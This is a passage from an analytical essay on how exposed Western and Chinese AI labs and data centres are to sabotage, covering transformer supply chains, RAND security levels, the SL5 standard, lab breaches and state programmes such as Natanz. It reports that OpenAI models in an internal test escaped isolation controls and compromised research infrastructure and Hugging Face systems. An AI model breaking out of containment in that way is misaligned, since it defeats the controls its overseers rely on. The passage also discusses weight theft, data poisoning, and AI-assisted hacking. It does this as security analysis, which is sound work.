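But the forecasts get worse if trade breaks down. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports the results of a modelling study by Yao and Dvorkin (2026), *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*. If demand for electricity stays high, the United States will be almost 15 per cent short of transformers over the next four years. If it also loses up to 70 per cent of the materials it buys from unstable trading partners, the shortage grows to about 25 per cent. With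 modest growth in demand and no such disruption, there are enough transformers. Two countries that were sabotaging each other's data centres would very probably restrict trade as well, so the 25 per cent scenario is the better basis for planning.

The two-year wait applies to a new customer who joins the back of the queue. The owner of a damaged site could end an outage sooner by using a spare, taking a transformer from another site still under construction, or paying more. Yury Dvorkin, one of the study's authors, expects manufacturers to supply "whoever can pay the highest premium", and few buyers can outbid a hyperscaler. Harris and Harris add that special government authorities could cut the wait considerably.

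Two things limit these shortcuts. Manufacturers typically build transformers to order, so a unit meant for one site may not suit another, which is why the Johns Hopkins researchers recommend more standard designs. The damaged equipment may also belong to the local electricity company, which has less money than its largest customer, though the customer might choose to pay. Losing major electrical equipment could therefore cause an outage at a single site of a few months with spares and priority, or of two years or more without them. The security lead's estimate is towards the lower end of that range, but the redactions make it impossible to tell whether the lead was thinking of a transformer.

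### Chinese and Taiwanese parts

Many of the replacements would come from abroad. RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* calculates that American factories met only 20 per cent of domestic demand for large power transformers in 2025. Most imports of grid equipment come from Mexico, Southeast Asia and Europe, but China's share has grown quickly. Tom's Hardware, citing figures from Bloomberg and Wood Mackenzie, reports that American imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. China also supplies over 40 per cent of the batteries the United States imports.

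Data centre companies drove much of the recent demand. Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* reports that electricity companies have largely avoided Chinese suppliers since the government first restricted such purchases in 2020, while data centres have bought Chinese units to shorten their waits. This is one of the clearer cases of private companies' priorities making American AI more exposed. But many electricity companies are private too, and they behaved differently because the government had told them it considered Chinese equipment a threat.

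China could exploit the dependence in two ways, by tampering with equipment or by withholding it. There is little public evidence of tampering. Harris and Harris state that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage, and that Chinese-made transformers are known to have contained such components. For the second claim, they cite a Christian Broadcasting Network story. In *Power Surge* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission refers more cautiously to "risks for cyber espionage and sabotage", which it takes seriously because Chinese state hackers have already sought footholds in American infrastructure. Using a hidden back door would also hurt China, because once investigators found it, American buyers would start removing similar equipment everywhere and Chinese manufacturers would lose customers around the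 world.

China could withhold equipment without using secret electronics. Harris and Harris expect that it would never announce such a policy. Deliveries to American data centres would slow, and buyers would blame high demand or shipping problems.

In August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign grid equipment. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) lists AI and data centres among the reasons a successful attack would now do more harm. The order lets the energy secretary block purchases that carry an undue risk of sabotage or supply disruption, and require companies to monitor, isolate or replace equipment they already have. The detailed rules are due by 24 December. Their effect on data centres is uncertain, because the order covers the high-voltage system and excludes local distribution. Holland &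 Knight (2026), a law firm, thinks this distinction could matter a good deal to developers. *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, a briefing by another law firm, Norton Rose Fulbright, says the administration is considering a similar ban for equipment inside data centres.

A ban on Chinese transformers would reduce the risk of hidden back doors at American sites, but Wood Mackenzie expects it to worsen the transformer shortage, particularly for the large units that data centres need. Until other factories make up the shortfall, a site that lost a transformer for any reason would probably take longer to recover.

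Western data centres depend more on Taiwan than on China for their computers. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for domestic manufacturing, says that production of finished servers for the American market has largely left China, but that the United States still imports more than 95 per cent of its servers. Taiwan is a major source of these servers and also makes most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design.

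Harris and Harris draw attention to the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server's temperature and power supply and keeps working even when the server is off. It has such deep access to the machine that an intruder who controlled it could do serious damage. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of the world's supply. Harris and Harris assume that Chinese intelligence has already targeted the company, but they present no evidence of a successful intrusion. They want an American alternative with a design simple enough to inspect, and they expect that moving critical supply chains to the United States or its allies would take years. With that share of the world market, ASPEED very likely has its chips in many Chinese servers too, so this weakness may not be particularly Western.

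### What China depends on

China makes more electrical equipment than any other country and could presumably replace a transformer faster than the United States could, but it has difficulty getting chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese AI companies get about 24 per cent of their compute by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, in Malaysia for example, and another 22 per cent from smuggled chips. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, gives these figures and the think tank's forecast that Chinese companies would have 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The five American sites in the table above have about 4.85 million. The think tank and the table's source may count differently, but these five sites seem to have roughly as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

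Estimates of smuggling are inherently uncertain, but a separate analysis points in the same direction. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with more than 1.5 GW of power capacity had ended up in China, which is more than the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

The United States has begun to cut off the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad without attacking anything. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). Foreign data centres now need a licence to rent a Chinese company more compute than about 750 H100s provide, and existing suppliers have until February to get one or stop. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to foreign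 compute. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that Tencent and Alibaba have also warned of delays.

If those predictions are right, an export rule may damage some Chinese labs more than sabotaging a single data centre would. The rule also leaves Washington with less to threaten, because a government cannot deter a future attack with a penalty it has already imposed.

Chinese companies are turning to domestic suppliers for AI chips. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) describes how Huawei and others are overtaking Nvidia, which once had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market. Horinger already runs on Huawei chips. But domestic chips are harder to use for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips,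 when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

The larger constraint is volume. Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Chinese factories also lag in making the chips themselves. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, and export controls keep these machines out of China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's.

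The United States and China would therefore struggle with different repairs. A Chinese data centre would probably recover from damage to its power supply sooner than an American one. If a fire destroyed its servers, an American company could order more from Nvidia, though this would delay some other project, while a Chinese company might have no legal source for the same chips. An American operator's dependence on Chinese transformers doesn't make its site the softer target in every respect, since state protection of a Chinese site wouldn't help replace its chips.

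### Distance, spare capacity and policing

Distance is the most obvious protection American sites have that doesn't appear in a security audit. The Iranian drones that damaged Amazon's Gulf sites could not have flown to Texas. China has missiles that could, but firing one at the American mainland would be an act of war against a nuclear power. A cheap, deniable attack on a site in Texas would require people in the country.

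Those people would have to avoid the police and the FBI while preparing the attack and afterwards. An arrest could also identify the government behind the attack and end its deniability. Harris and Harris accept that no data centre can become "an impenetrable fortress". They would settle for enough security to make attacks traceable, so that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate. Domestic policing also protects Chinese sites, perhaps more effectively, since the Chinese police face fewer legal limits on whom they may watch.

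Spare capacity reduces the harm from a successful attack. The sites in Epoch AI's database use on average 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. On paper, the unused capacity is at least 3 GW, more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2. But a lab couldn't simply move its work there, because the idle chips belong to many companies and are scattered across many sites. Some are idle only for moments at a time, and a large training run needs thousands of chips that work closely together. A hyperscaler with several big campuses could shift its most important work and make less urgent customers wait, but an attack would do much more harm to a lab that had most of its training chips at the site that was hit.

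Distance and American policing protect only data centres in the United States, and companies face pressure to build elsewhere. Brookings describes years-long waits for grid connections in some areas, local opposition, and bills for statewide moratoriums on new data centres, while Gulf states offer cheap energy and quick permits. Measures that make it harder to build in the United States could therefore push compute to places that missiles and drones can reach more easily.

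## Exposure of Western labs' networks and staff

Distance protects data centres in Texas from Iranian drones, but without entering a data centre, a hacker can attack a lab's computers from another continent, and a foreign intelligence service can approach its employees at a conference.

### RAND's five security levels

Most public discussion of lab security uses a scale introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. Each level stands for the strongest attackers that a lab could probably stop from stealing its model weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

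| Level | Attackers the lab can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals and small groups looking for easy victims |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those states |

The researchers also listed 38 ways to steal weights. Many are familiar from other industries, such as running malicious software, using stolen passwords, tampering with equipment before delivery, entering a building, and bribing or pressuring an employee. A few apply only to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The researchers included a method if they found it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented expected it to emerge, or if several experts testified to secret uses. An attacker needs only one method to work, so a lab with excellent software can still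 lose its weights through a careless supplier.

### Why the scale fits theft better than sabotage

RAND's scale measures protection against theft. The researchers deliberately left out a model's integrity (whether anyone has altered it) and its availability (whether it works when the lab needs it). Sabotage is an attack on one or both of these.

After a theft, a lab can keep working because it still has its model, chips and research plans, although the rival's copy may be a disaster for the lab's country. A saboteur who wipes the systems that manage a training run stops the work at once. Quietly corrupting the run could be worse, because the lab would keep using compute on a model that turns out badly. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, warned that such covert sabotage is very hard to detect and could set a lab back substantially. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group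 of lab engineers and security specialists trying to make the top security level achievable.

Theft and sabotage also call for different defences. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and the lab limits traffic out of the machines that hold them to 10 megabits per second. Copying the weights out would take more than 18 days, which gives the lab time to notice. The limit doesn't stop someone from damaging the weights, since that doesn't require sending them anywhere. Keeping spare copies in several buildings helps a lab recover from sabotage, but it also gives thieves more places to steal the weights from.

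A low security rating still suggests that a lab is more vulnerable to sabotage, because thieves and saboteurs both have to get in first. Thiergart adds that stolen research secrets can help an attacker plan better-informed sabotage. In the formula for expected damage, a lab's security level helps estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, but it is almost no help in estimating how much capacity the lab would lose or for how long.

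### Where the labs stood in late 2026

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. This was a personal judgement from someone who works closely with the labs, and it is now a year and a half old.

The latest estimate is surprisingly similar. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 (The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, agreed that they were "not even fully" at that level (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Either the labs have improved slowly since May 2025, or the scale is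 too coarse to show their progress.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The objection is fair, because outside reviewers have to rely on published documents and on what people tell them, and Anthropic says it limits what it publishes about security to avoid helping attackers. The true level of security could be higher or lower than the reviewers think.

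But Anthropic doesn't claim much more in its own documents. Its most capable models have to meet a security standard called ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers the standard covers: criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad techniques against many victims at once. The list does not include a state that targets Anthropic specifically and devises a new attack to do so, as a government retaliating for the sabotage of its own AI would.

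Anthropic was blunter in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the company called sophisticated insiders, and states using previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer had good enough security against them. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, though it has some reason to say that its competitors share it.

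In July 2026 a security start-up called Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, as Harjas (2026) recounts in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. According to the news report Harjas links to, the hackers used tools built on Anthropic's Claude, reached OpenAI's internal code and submitted a harmless change to prove it. The change matters more for sabotage than for theft, because it showed that the intruders could propose edits as well as read the code. At most software companies a colleague has to approve such an edit before it takes effect, so Hacktron would still have needed at least that approval to do damage.

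OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during an internal cybersecurity test. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the models started inside the company, whereas a foreign hacker would start outside. Still, the internal barriers failed to stop a capable intruder that was already past the outer ones.

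Nearly all of this evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI could be better or worse.

### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the top security level would require. The first draft, dated March 2026, has 43 controls in ten families, ranging from building access to supplier vetting. It supplements the American government's general catalogue of security controls and includes only measures that take years to prepare. The aim is for labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

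The draft assumes an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. To keep such an opponent out, a lab would do its research on a network with no outside connections. The model weights would sit in more restricted enclaves inside it, where only tested and approved code could run. Staff would pass through five tiers of vetting, and even those in the top tier could enter the protected areas only in pairs.

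Unlike RAND in 2024, Thiergart and colleagues set out to protect integrity and availability as well as secrecy, but their treatment of sabotage is less settled. Their building requirements depend on whether a lab is worried only about theft or also about sabotage, and at least one measure against theft could make sabotage more damaging. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to spread a training run over several sites. A lab that followed the rule might therefore have its most important run depend on one site's transformers and cooling.

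Closing the gap between SL3 and SL5 takes more than money. Thiergart and colleagues found that current AI chips fall short of their requirements. The memory protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on the host computer's processor, and chip makers don't design the chips' security to withstand physical attacks. Adding the missing protections takes years. Labs also need to screen outside data for material planted to corrupt a model, but nobody knows how to do this reliably against a sophisticated opponent. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet staff well enough without the government's help.

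The defences may also come too late. Thiergart and colleagues were mainly concerned with a lab that is close to automating AI research. At that point, Thiergart argued in the 2025 talk, rivals have the most reason to sabotage each other, because a few weeks' delay might decide who wins. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls it plausible that the company's systems could do the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. The company's deadline for broadly hardening its internal systems is July 2027, and SL5 is at least a year or so beyond that. If Anthropic is right about its models, the most dangerous period will begin before the defences are ready. Whether labs should hurry towards SL5 anyway depends partly on how much it would slow them down.

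In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to find out how much the security measures would slow people down, and had left physical security for later. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. It has also started to attach digital signatures to the text that passes in and out of its models in internal use, which have so far caught one rare and harmless glitch, and it has a prototype that checks whether answers come from the right weights. Both are defences against tampering, which would count for little on the RAND scale.

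### Staff

Many frontier researchers sign papers, give talks and announce their new jobs online, so a foreign intelligence service can often work out who does what without hacking anything. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identified 44 ways for an outsider to obtain a lab's research techniques. Their experts rated the human routes, such as a careless remark at a party, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. This is again evidence about how secrets get out, not about how easily an attacker could damage a lab's systems.

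Researchers also move often between companies and take what they know with them. That makes secrets harder to keep, but it probably makes American AI as a whole harder to sabotage, because if an attack disrupts one lab, people at several others know how to do much the same work.

Foreign services target staff at Western AI labs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation that mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking employees of the software company Palantir. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs, and warned that foreign states might pressure employees after they join. The companies have responded by adopting some intelligence-agency practices. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles in its offices, Anthropic has recruited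 former intelligence staff to watch for threats from its own employees, and Meta keeps its top AI team in a building that other staff cannot enter.

In the best-known insider case to reach a verdict, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had taken hundreds of confidential files about Google's AI hardware and software while working there as an engineer. The closest example of sabotage comes from China, where ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. The company called reports of enormous losses exaggerated, and it later sued the intern in a Beijing court. The intern had no known link to a foreign state, but the case shows that a lab in a closed society also has to trust the people with access to its training runs.

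Harris and Harris go further than any court has, reporting that some of the people they interviewed believed Chinese intelligence had already penetrated the leading American labs. Those people may have had good reasons, and a successful spy would leave little public trace. But their testimony is anonymous and comes without a forensic report or a named agent that anyone else could check. It also concerns spying rather than sabotage. A service might be reluctant to use a well-placed source for sabotage, since the investigation afterwards could expose the source and end the flow of information.

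Discussions of insider risk easily turn to nationality. Thiergart informally estimates that a very high share of the technical staff at American labs are not US citizens, and that some of them may hold critical positions in which the labs could not replace them. Nationality is not evidence of disloyalty, and citizens can also take bribes or hold grudges. A foreign government may find it easier to threaten someone whose parents live under its rule, but that person is a potential victim who needs a safe way to report the threat. Thiergart would welcome anyone who wants to work for the American side and can pass suitable checks, and considers government security clearances too slow for the industry. The SL5 draft has a rule that people enter protected areas in pairs, which has the advantage that it applies equally to everyone.

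### What openness brings to light

An open society also makes such weaknesses easier to find and fix. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that Hacktron's break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme. OpenAI therefore had a chance to repair the fault before a hostile state used it.

An outside tip also alerted Anthropic in April 2026 that a few contractors at companies that label its data had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They had had access for several weeks, and Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of receiving the tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took weights or reached the core networks. Anthropic's internal monitoring had evidently missed the problem, which might have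 lasted much longer without the tip.

Companies sometimes publish their failings voluntarily. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) was at first sceptical of Anthropic's reports but changed his mind because the August one revealed alarming things the company could have withheld. Employees can speak up too, and researchers from the labs were among Harris and Harris's sources. A scientist in a secret state laboratory who described its weaknesses to foreign consultants would probably go to prison.

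Attackers read these disclosures too. Anthropic blacks out parts of its public roadmap for this reason, although it circulates the full version widely, to every full-time employee. A secretive programme might also soon be able to do without outside testers. Anthropic built an automated system to look for holes in the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with people competing for cash rewards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two rather than weeks or months. Network security is a different problem, but if similar tools work there, a closed laboratory could find many of its own faults.

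The public knows about Hacktron, the contractors and the escaped models because the victims are American companies. This is partly why American labs look less secure than labs in closed countries.

### Cheap attacks by AI

All these estimates assume that a serious attack needs skilled, expensive people. That is becoming less true because AI can now do part of the work. According to OpenAI, AI can help attackers steal login details, exploit flaws and move faster. Harjas notes that security start-ups have broken into frontier labs within hours, and Hacktron did so using Claude.

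Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers real cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and concludes that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. In December, American officials told the New York Times that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to enter sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to AsiaOne. China has historically denied such accusations. If the officials are right, some of the most closely guarded government systems in the United States were vulnerable to a state attacker, as the private labs probably are. The incident was apparently espionage and doesn't show that the agencies are as exposed as the labs, but it makes it harder to blame the labs' weakness on private ownership.

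Cheap attempts can shrink the advantage of a well-defended target. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agent's attempt costs $200, and that *p* is 2 per cent for a poorly defended lab and 0.1 per cent for a well-defended one:

| Attempts | Cost at $200 each | Poorly defended lab | Well-defended lab |
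|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 100 | $20,000 | 87% | 10% |
| 1,000 | $200,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

The second lab starts out 20 times safer but is still more likely than not to be broken into, and the attacks would cost little by the standards of most governments. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that defenders learn nothing from failed ones. In practice, a lab that spots the tenth attempt can block the next 990, so noticing and repairing faults quickly matters more as attacks get cheaper.

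American labs have an advantage in defence because they can use their newest models on their own systems before anyone else has them. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. Chinese labs have weaker models for defending their networks, and the NSA reportedly already uses Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. DeepSeek and Alibaba also serve customers over the internet, so, like OpenAI, they can't rely on an isolated network for protection. An AI agent would find it much harder to reach a secret state programme with no outside connections, or a private lab that had built the network described in the SL5 draft.

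For these reasons, cheaper attacks probably make both Western labs and their state-run rivals more vulnerable, rather than only widening the gap between them. Countries with little AI of their own may gain the most. North Korea, for example, could soon afford a serious attack on an American lab.

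## How well protected state-run programmes have been

A government can protect a secret programme by isolating its network, moving researchers into a guarded compound, investigating their pasts and tapping their phones. It can also keep the site off public maps, put air defences around it and jail anyone who talks about its faults. A private company can do little of this. Secrecy also helps after an attack, because a saboteur who can't see the damage doesn't know whether to try again.

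That is the strongest argument for the third premise, that state-run programmes are harder to hit. It holds only if governments use these powers and the powers work against another government. Strikes on Iranian data centres have shown that air defences can fail.

### The sealed zone

The clearest picture of a well-protected state programme comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story about a race between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. In the scenario, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. It creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre and secure housing for researchers, and sends more than 80 per cent of its new AI chips there.

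In February 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, and the American president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent in return. By then the zone holds 40 per cent of China's AI compute. Its networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no outside connections, and its staff know only about their own part of the work. The American attacks do no serious immediate damage.

The story draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and Kokotajlo and the other writers call it their best guess. But the attack fails because they wrote it that way, so its failure is not evidence that a real zone would survive an attack. The president in the story also responds to a theft with sabotage, which is not quite retaliation in kind.

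*Security Forecast*, a supplement by Dean (2025), who co-wrote the story, is much less encouraging about the zone. It rates each project's security on an adapted version of RAND's levels and estimates how far each side's sabotage slows the other's research.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level, American project | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
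| Security level, Chinese project | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| American project slowed by | <1% | <1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Chinese project slowed by | <1% | <1% | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |

In the forecast, the Chinese project is better protected than its American rival for part of 2027, but by the end of the year it is losing eight times as much to sabotage. On the method in Dean's notes, a 40 per cent slowdown means that DeepCent's AI speeds up its research 200-fold instead of about 333-fold. Dean attributes the greater loss to American AI becoming so much better at hacking that it outweighs the zone's defences. Dean thinks the Chinese project would have fared far worse without the air gap. On the forecast's assumptions, then, a state-run programme can be better protected than its rival and still be easier to disrupt.

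Dean based some of these figures on informal polls of security professionals, who were making informed guesses about programmes that don't exist. The poll most relevant to sabotage had ten respondents. On average, they put the chance that a government project's 200 top researchers would include a foreign spy or someone acting under coercion at 51 per cent for an American project and 32 per cent for a Chinese one.

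Dean expected the leading American company to be at level 3 in December 2026, which is close to recent press estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. The forecast that the Chinese project would rise from level 1 to level 3 during 2026 depended on Beijing merging China's AI companies from the middle of the year. There is no sign that it has, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are still separate companies. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, which a sealed zone in China could not protect.

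### Los Alamos and Natanz

During the Second World War, the US Army ran the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the atomic bomb. The Army controlled the site, decided who could enter and censored the mail, but at least four people there spied for the Soviet Union. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) names them as the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the Army machinist David Greenglass and the Army technician Oscar Seborer. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki.

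The failure was in vetting. According to a history page from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Fuchs had begun spying for the Soviets in Britain before he was admitted with the British Mission. Dean takes the wartime project as a rough guide to how common spies might be in an American AI project, and starts from five spies among the 1,000 most important staff. But the four spies at Los Alamos copied secrets, and nobody is known to have sabotaged the bomb's design, so the case is much better evidence about theft than about disruption.

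The best-documented sabotage of a guarded state programme took place at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the useful form of uranium from the rest. Iran owned the site, guarded it and kept the control systems off the internet. In late 2009 or early 2010, it had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, judged that Stuxnet, malicious software built to damage such machines while hiding its presence, was a reasonable but unproven explanation. But a 2017 New York Times investigation, published in the Star-Advertiser as *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, attributed the destruction to a secret NSA operation.

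The air gap failed because people still had to work on the isolated machines, and one of them probably carried the software in without knowing it. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) points to contractors, who may be excellent engineers in a narrow field but poor at cybersecurity. It notes that almost every large industrial or military facility depends on them. A sealed data centre would too, at least for its power and cooling.

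Still, the damage was modest. The 1,000 centrifuges were about 11.5 per cent of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Inspectors' reports show roughly that number still out of use in August 2010, at least seven months after the breakdown. Multiplying the share lost by the time lost gives:

0.115 × 7 ≈ 0.8 months of the plant's installed capacity

The plant's output of enriched uranium even rose over the same winter, though it stayed well below what the machines could have produced. Albright and colleagues point out that the attackers may have wanted limited damage because it was easier to hide, so the small loss doesn't show how well the plant was defended. But according to the analysis in Schneier, the attack required vast resources and considerable intelligence, whereas one expert estimated that disabling an American data centre would cost $20,000.

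Such attacks take time as well as money. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet could have needed months to get from ordinary computers in Iran to the plant's controls, and the attackers must have studied those controls beforehand. An isolated site is therefore much harder to hit in retaliation within weeks than in a long campaign of prevention, unless the retaliating government had prepared access before the crisis. This is the strongest historical support for the third premise, but it applies only to programmes that a state has really isolated.

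### Secrets that American agencies lost

Most government systems are not protected like Natanz. In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, announced a data theft. SC Media's *Congressional report faults OPM over breach preparedness and response* reports the theft of personnel data on 4.2 million government employees and security clearance files on 21.5 million people, with fingerprints for 5.6 million of them. CBS News reported that the intruder had logged in with a contractor's credentials and then moved around the network for months.

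The US government owned the Office of Personnel Management's systems and set the rules for them. *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, concluded that the theft was preventable and that the agency's leaders had failed to act on repeated recommendations from their inspector general. Most of the harm fell on other people, as it does when a company won't pay for security.

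OPM was an ordinary office, so its failure doesn't show that a top-secret project would be as careless, but the theft could still have weakened secret projects. Clearance files describe people's debts, relatives and past troubles, which a foreign service would want to know before pressuring someone with a secret job. The state's power to vet its staff had produced a valuable collection of files, which a different part of the state had guarded badly.

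The NSA is a fairer test, because it is among the most secretive American agencies and specialises in breaking into other people's networks. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the agency's hacking tools. The tools came from the unit that had reportedly attacked Natanz. Some of the unit's work was so sensitive that the agency had at first stored it only in safes. The Star-Advertiser reported that, fifteen months into the investigation, officials still didn't know whether the cause was a hack, probably by Russia, or an insider, or both. They also suspected Russia over a similar leak from the CIA.

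None of the files the Shadow Brokers published was newer than 2013, the year Edward Snowden, a contractor, left with a huge number of NSA documents. The agency then spent millions of dollars guarding against insiders, so the Shadow Brokers may have obtained the tools before the new measures took effect. But in 2015 and 2016 the authorities arrested two people who had worked for the agency's hacking unit and taken classified material home, one of them over many years. The agency also had trouble keeping good people. Young hackers there were lucky to earn $80,000 a year, while those who left for private companies routinely earned well over $100,000.

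This theft had much the same effect as sabotage, unlike the theft of model weights. A hacking tool loses most of its value once its targets can study it, so the agency had to rebuild much of its arsenal and started fewer new operations.

Hackers have continued to break into American agencies. In August 2026 the government said that Chinese hackers had breached the Justice Department, NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate (CNA, *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*, 2026). The Justice Department also said that two of the platforms involved were run by a China-based firm whose clients included China's military and its civilian intelligence agency.

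### Chinese state systems

The Chinese cases suggest that closed societies are also prone to failures like these American ones, so the American failures probably do not support the common claim.

In 2022 hackers offered to sell Shanghai police data that they said covered a billion people. Journalists checked samples and found real incidents and personal details. Hmaidi and Arcesati report in *Shanghai police-database breach exposes lax data protection* that the database required no password or other credentials, ran on software from 2017 and had been open to the internet for more than a year. The intruders also wiped the original database and left a ransom note, so they were apparently criminals rather than a foreign state.

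The police owned the data, but Alibaba's cloud business stored it. The authorities faulted Alibaba for the old software. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, argues that in any cloud contract the owner of the data is ultimately responsible for protecting it. When a state body rents servers from a private company, each can leave protecting the data to the other.

State power can also give insiders a reason to leak. Hmaidi and Arcesati see signs that dissatisfaction with the party's rule was behind some Chinese leaks. They cite the Xinjiang Papers, documents on the mass internment of Uyghurs that an official in the security apparatus reportedly offered for publication. The files seem to have been properly secured, but that could not prevent a leak by someone with permission to read them.

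In February 2024 an unknown person posted hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked foreign targets for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. The Chinese state controlled the contracts but not the company's offices or its employees' loyalty. A government that hires outside experts, whether Chinese or American, also depends on their employers' security.

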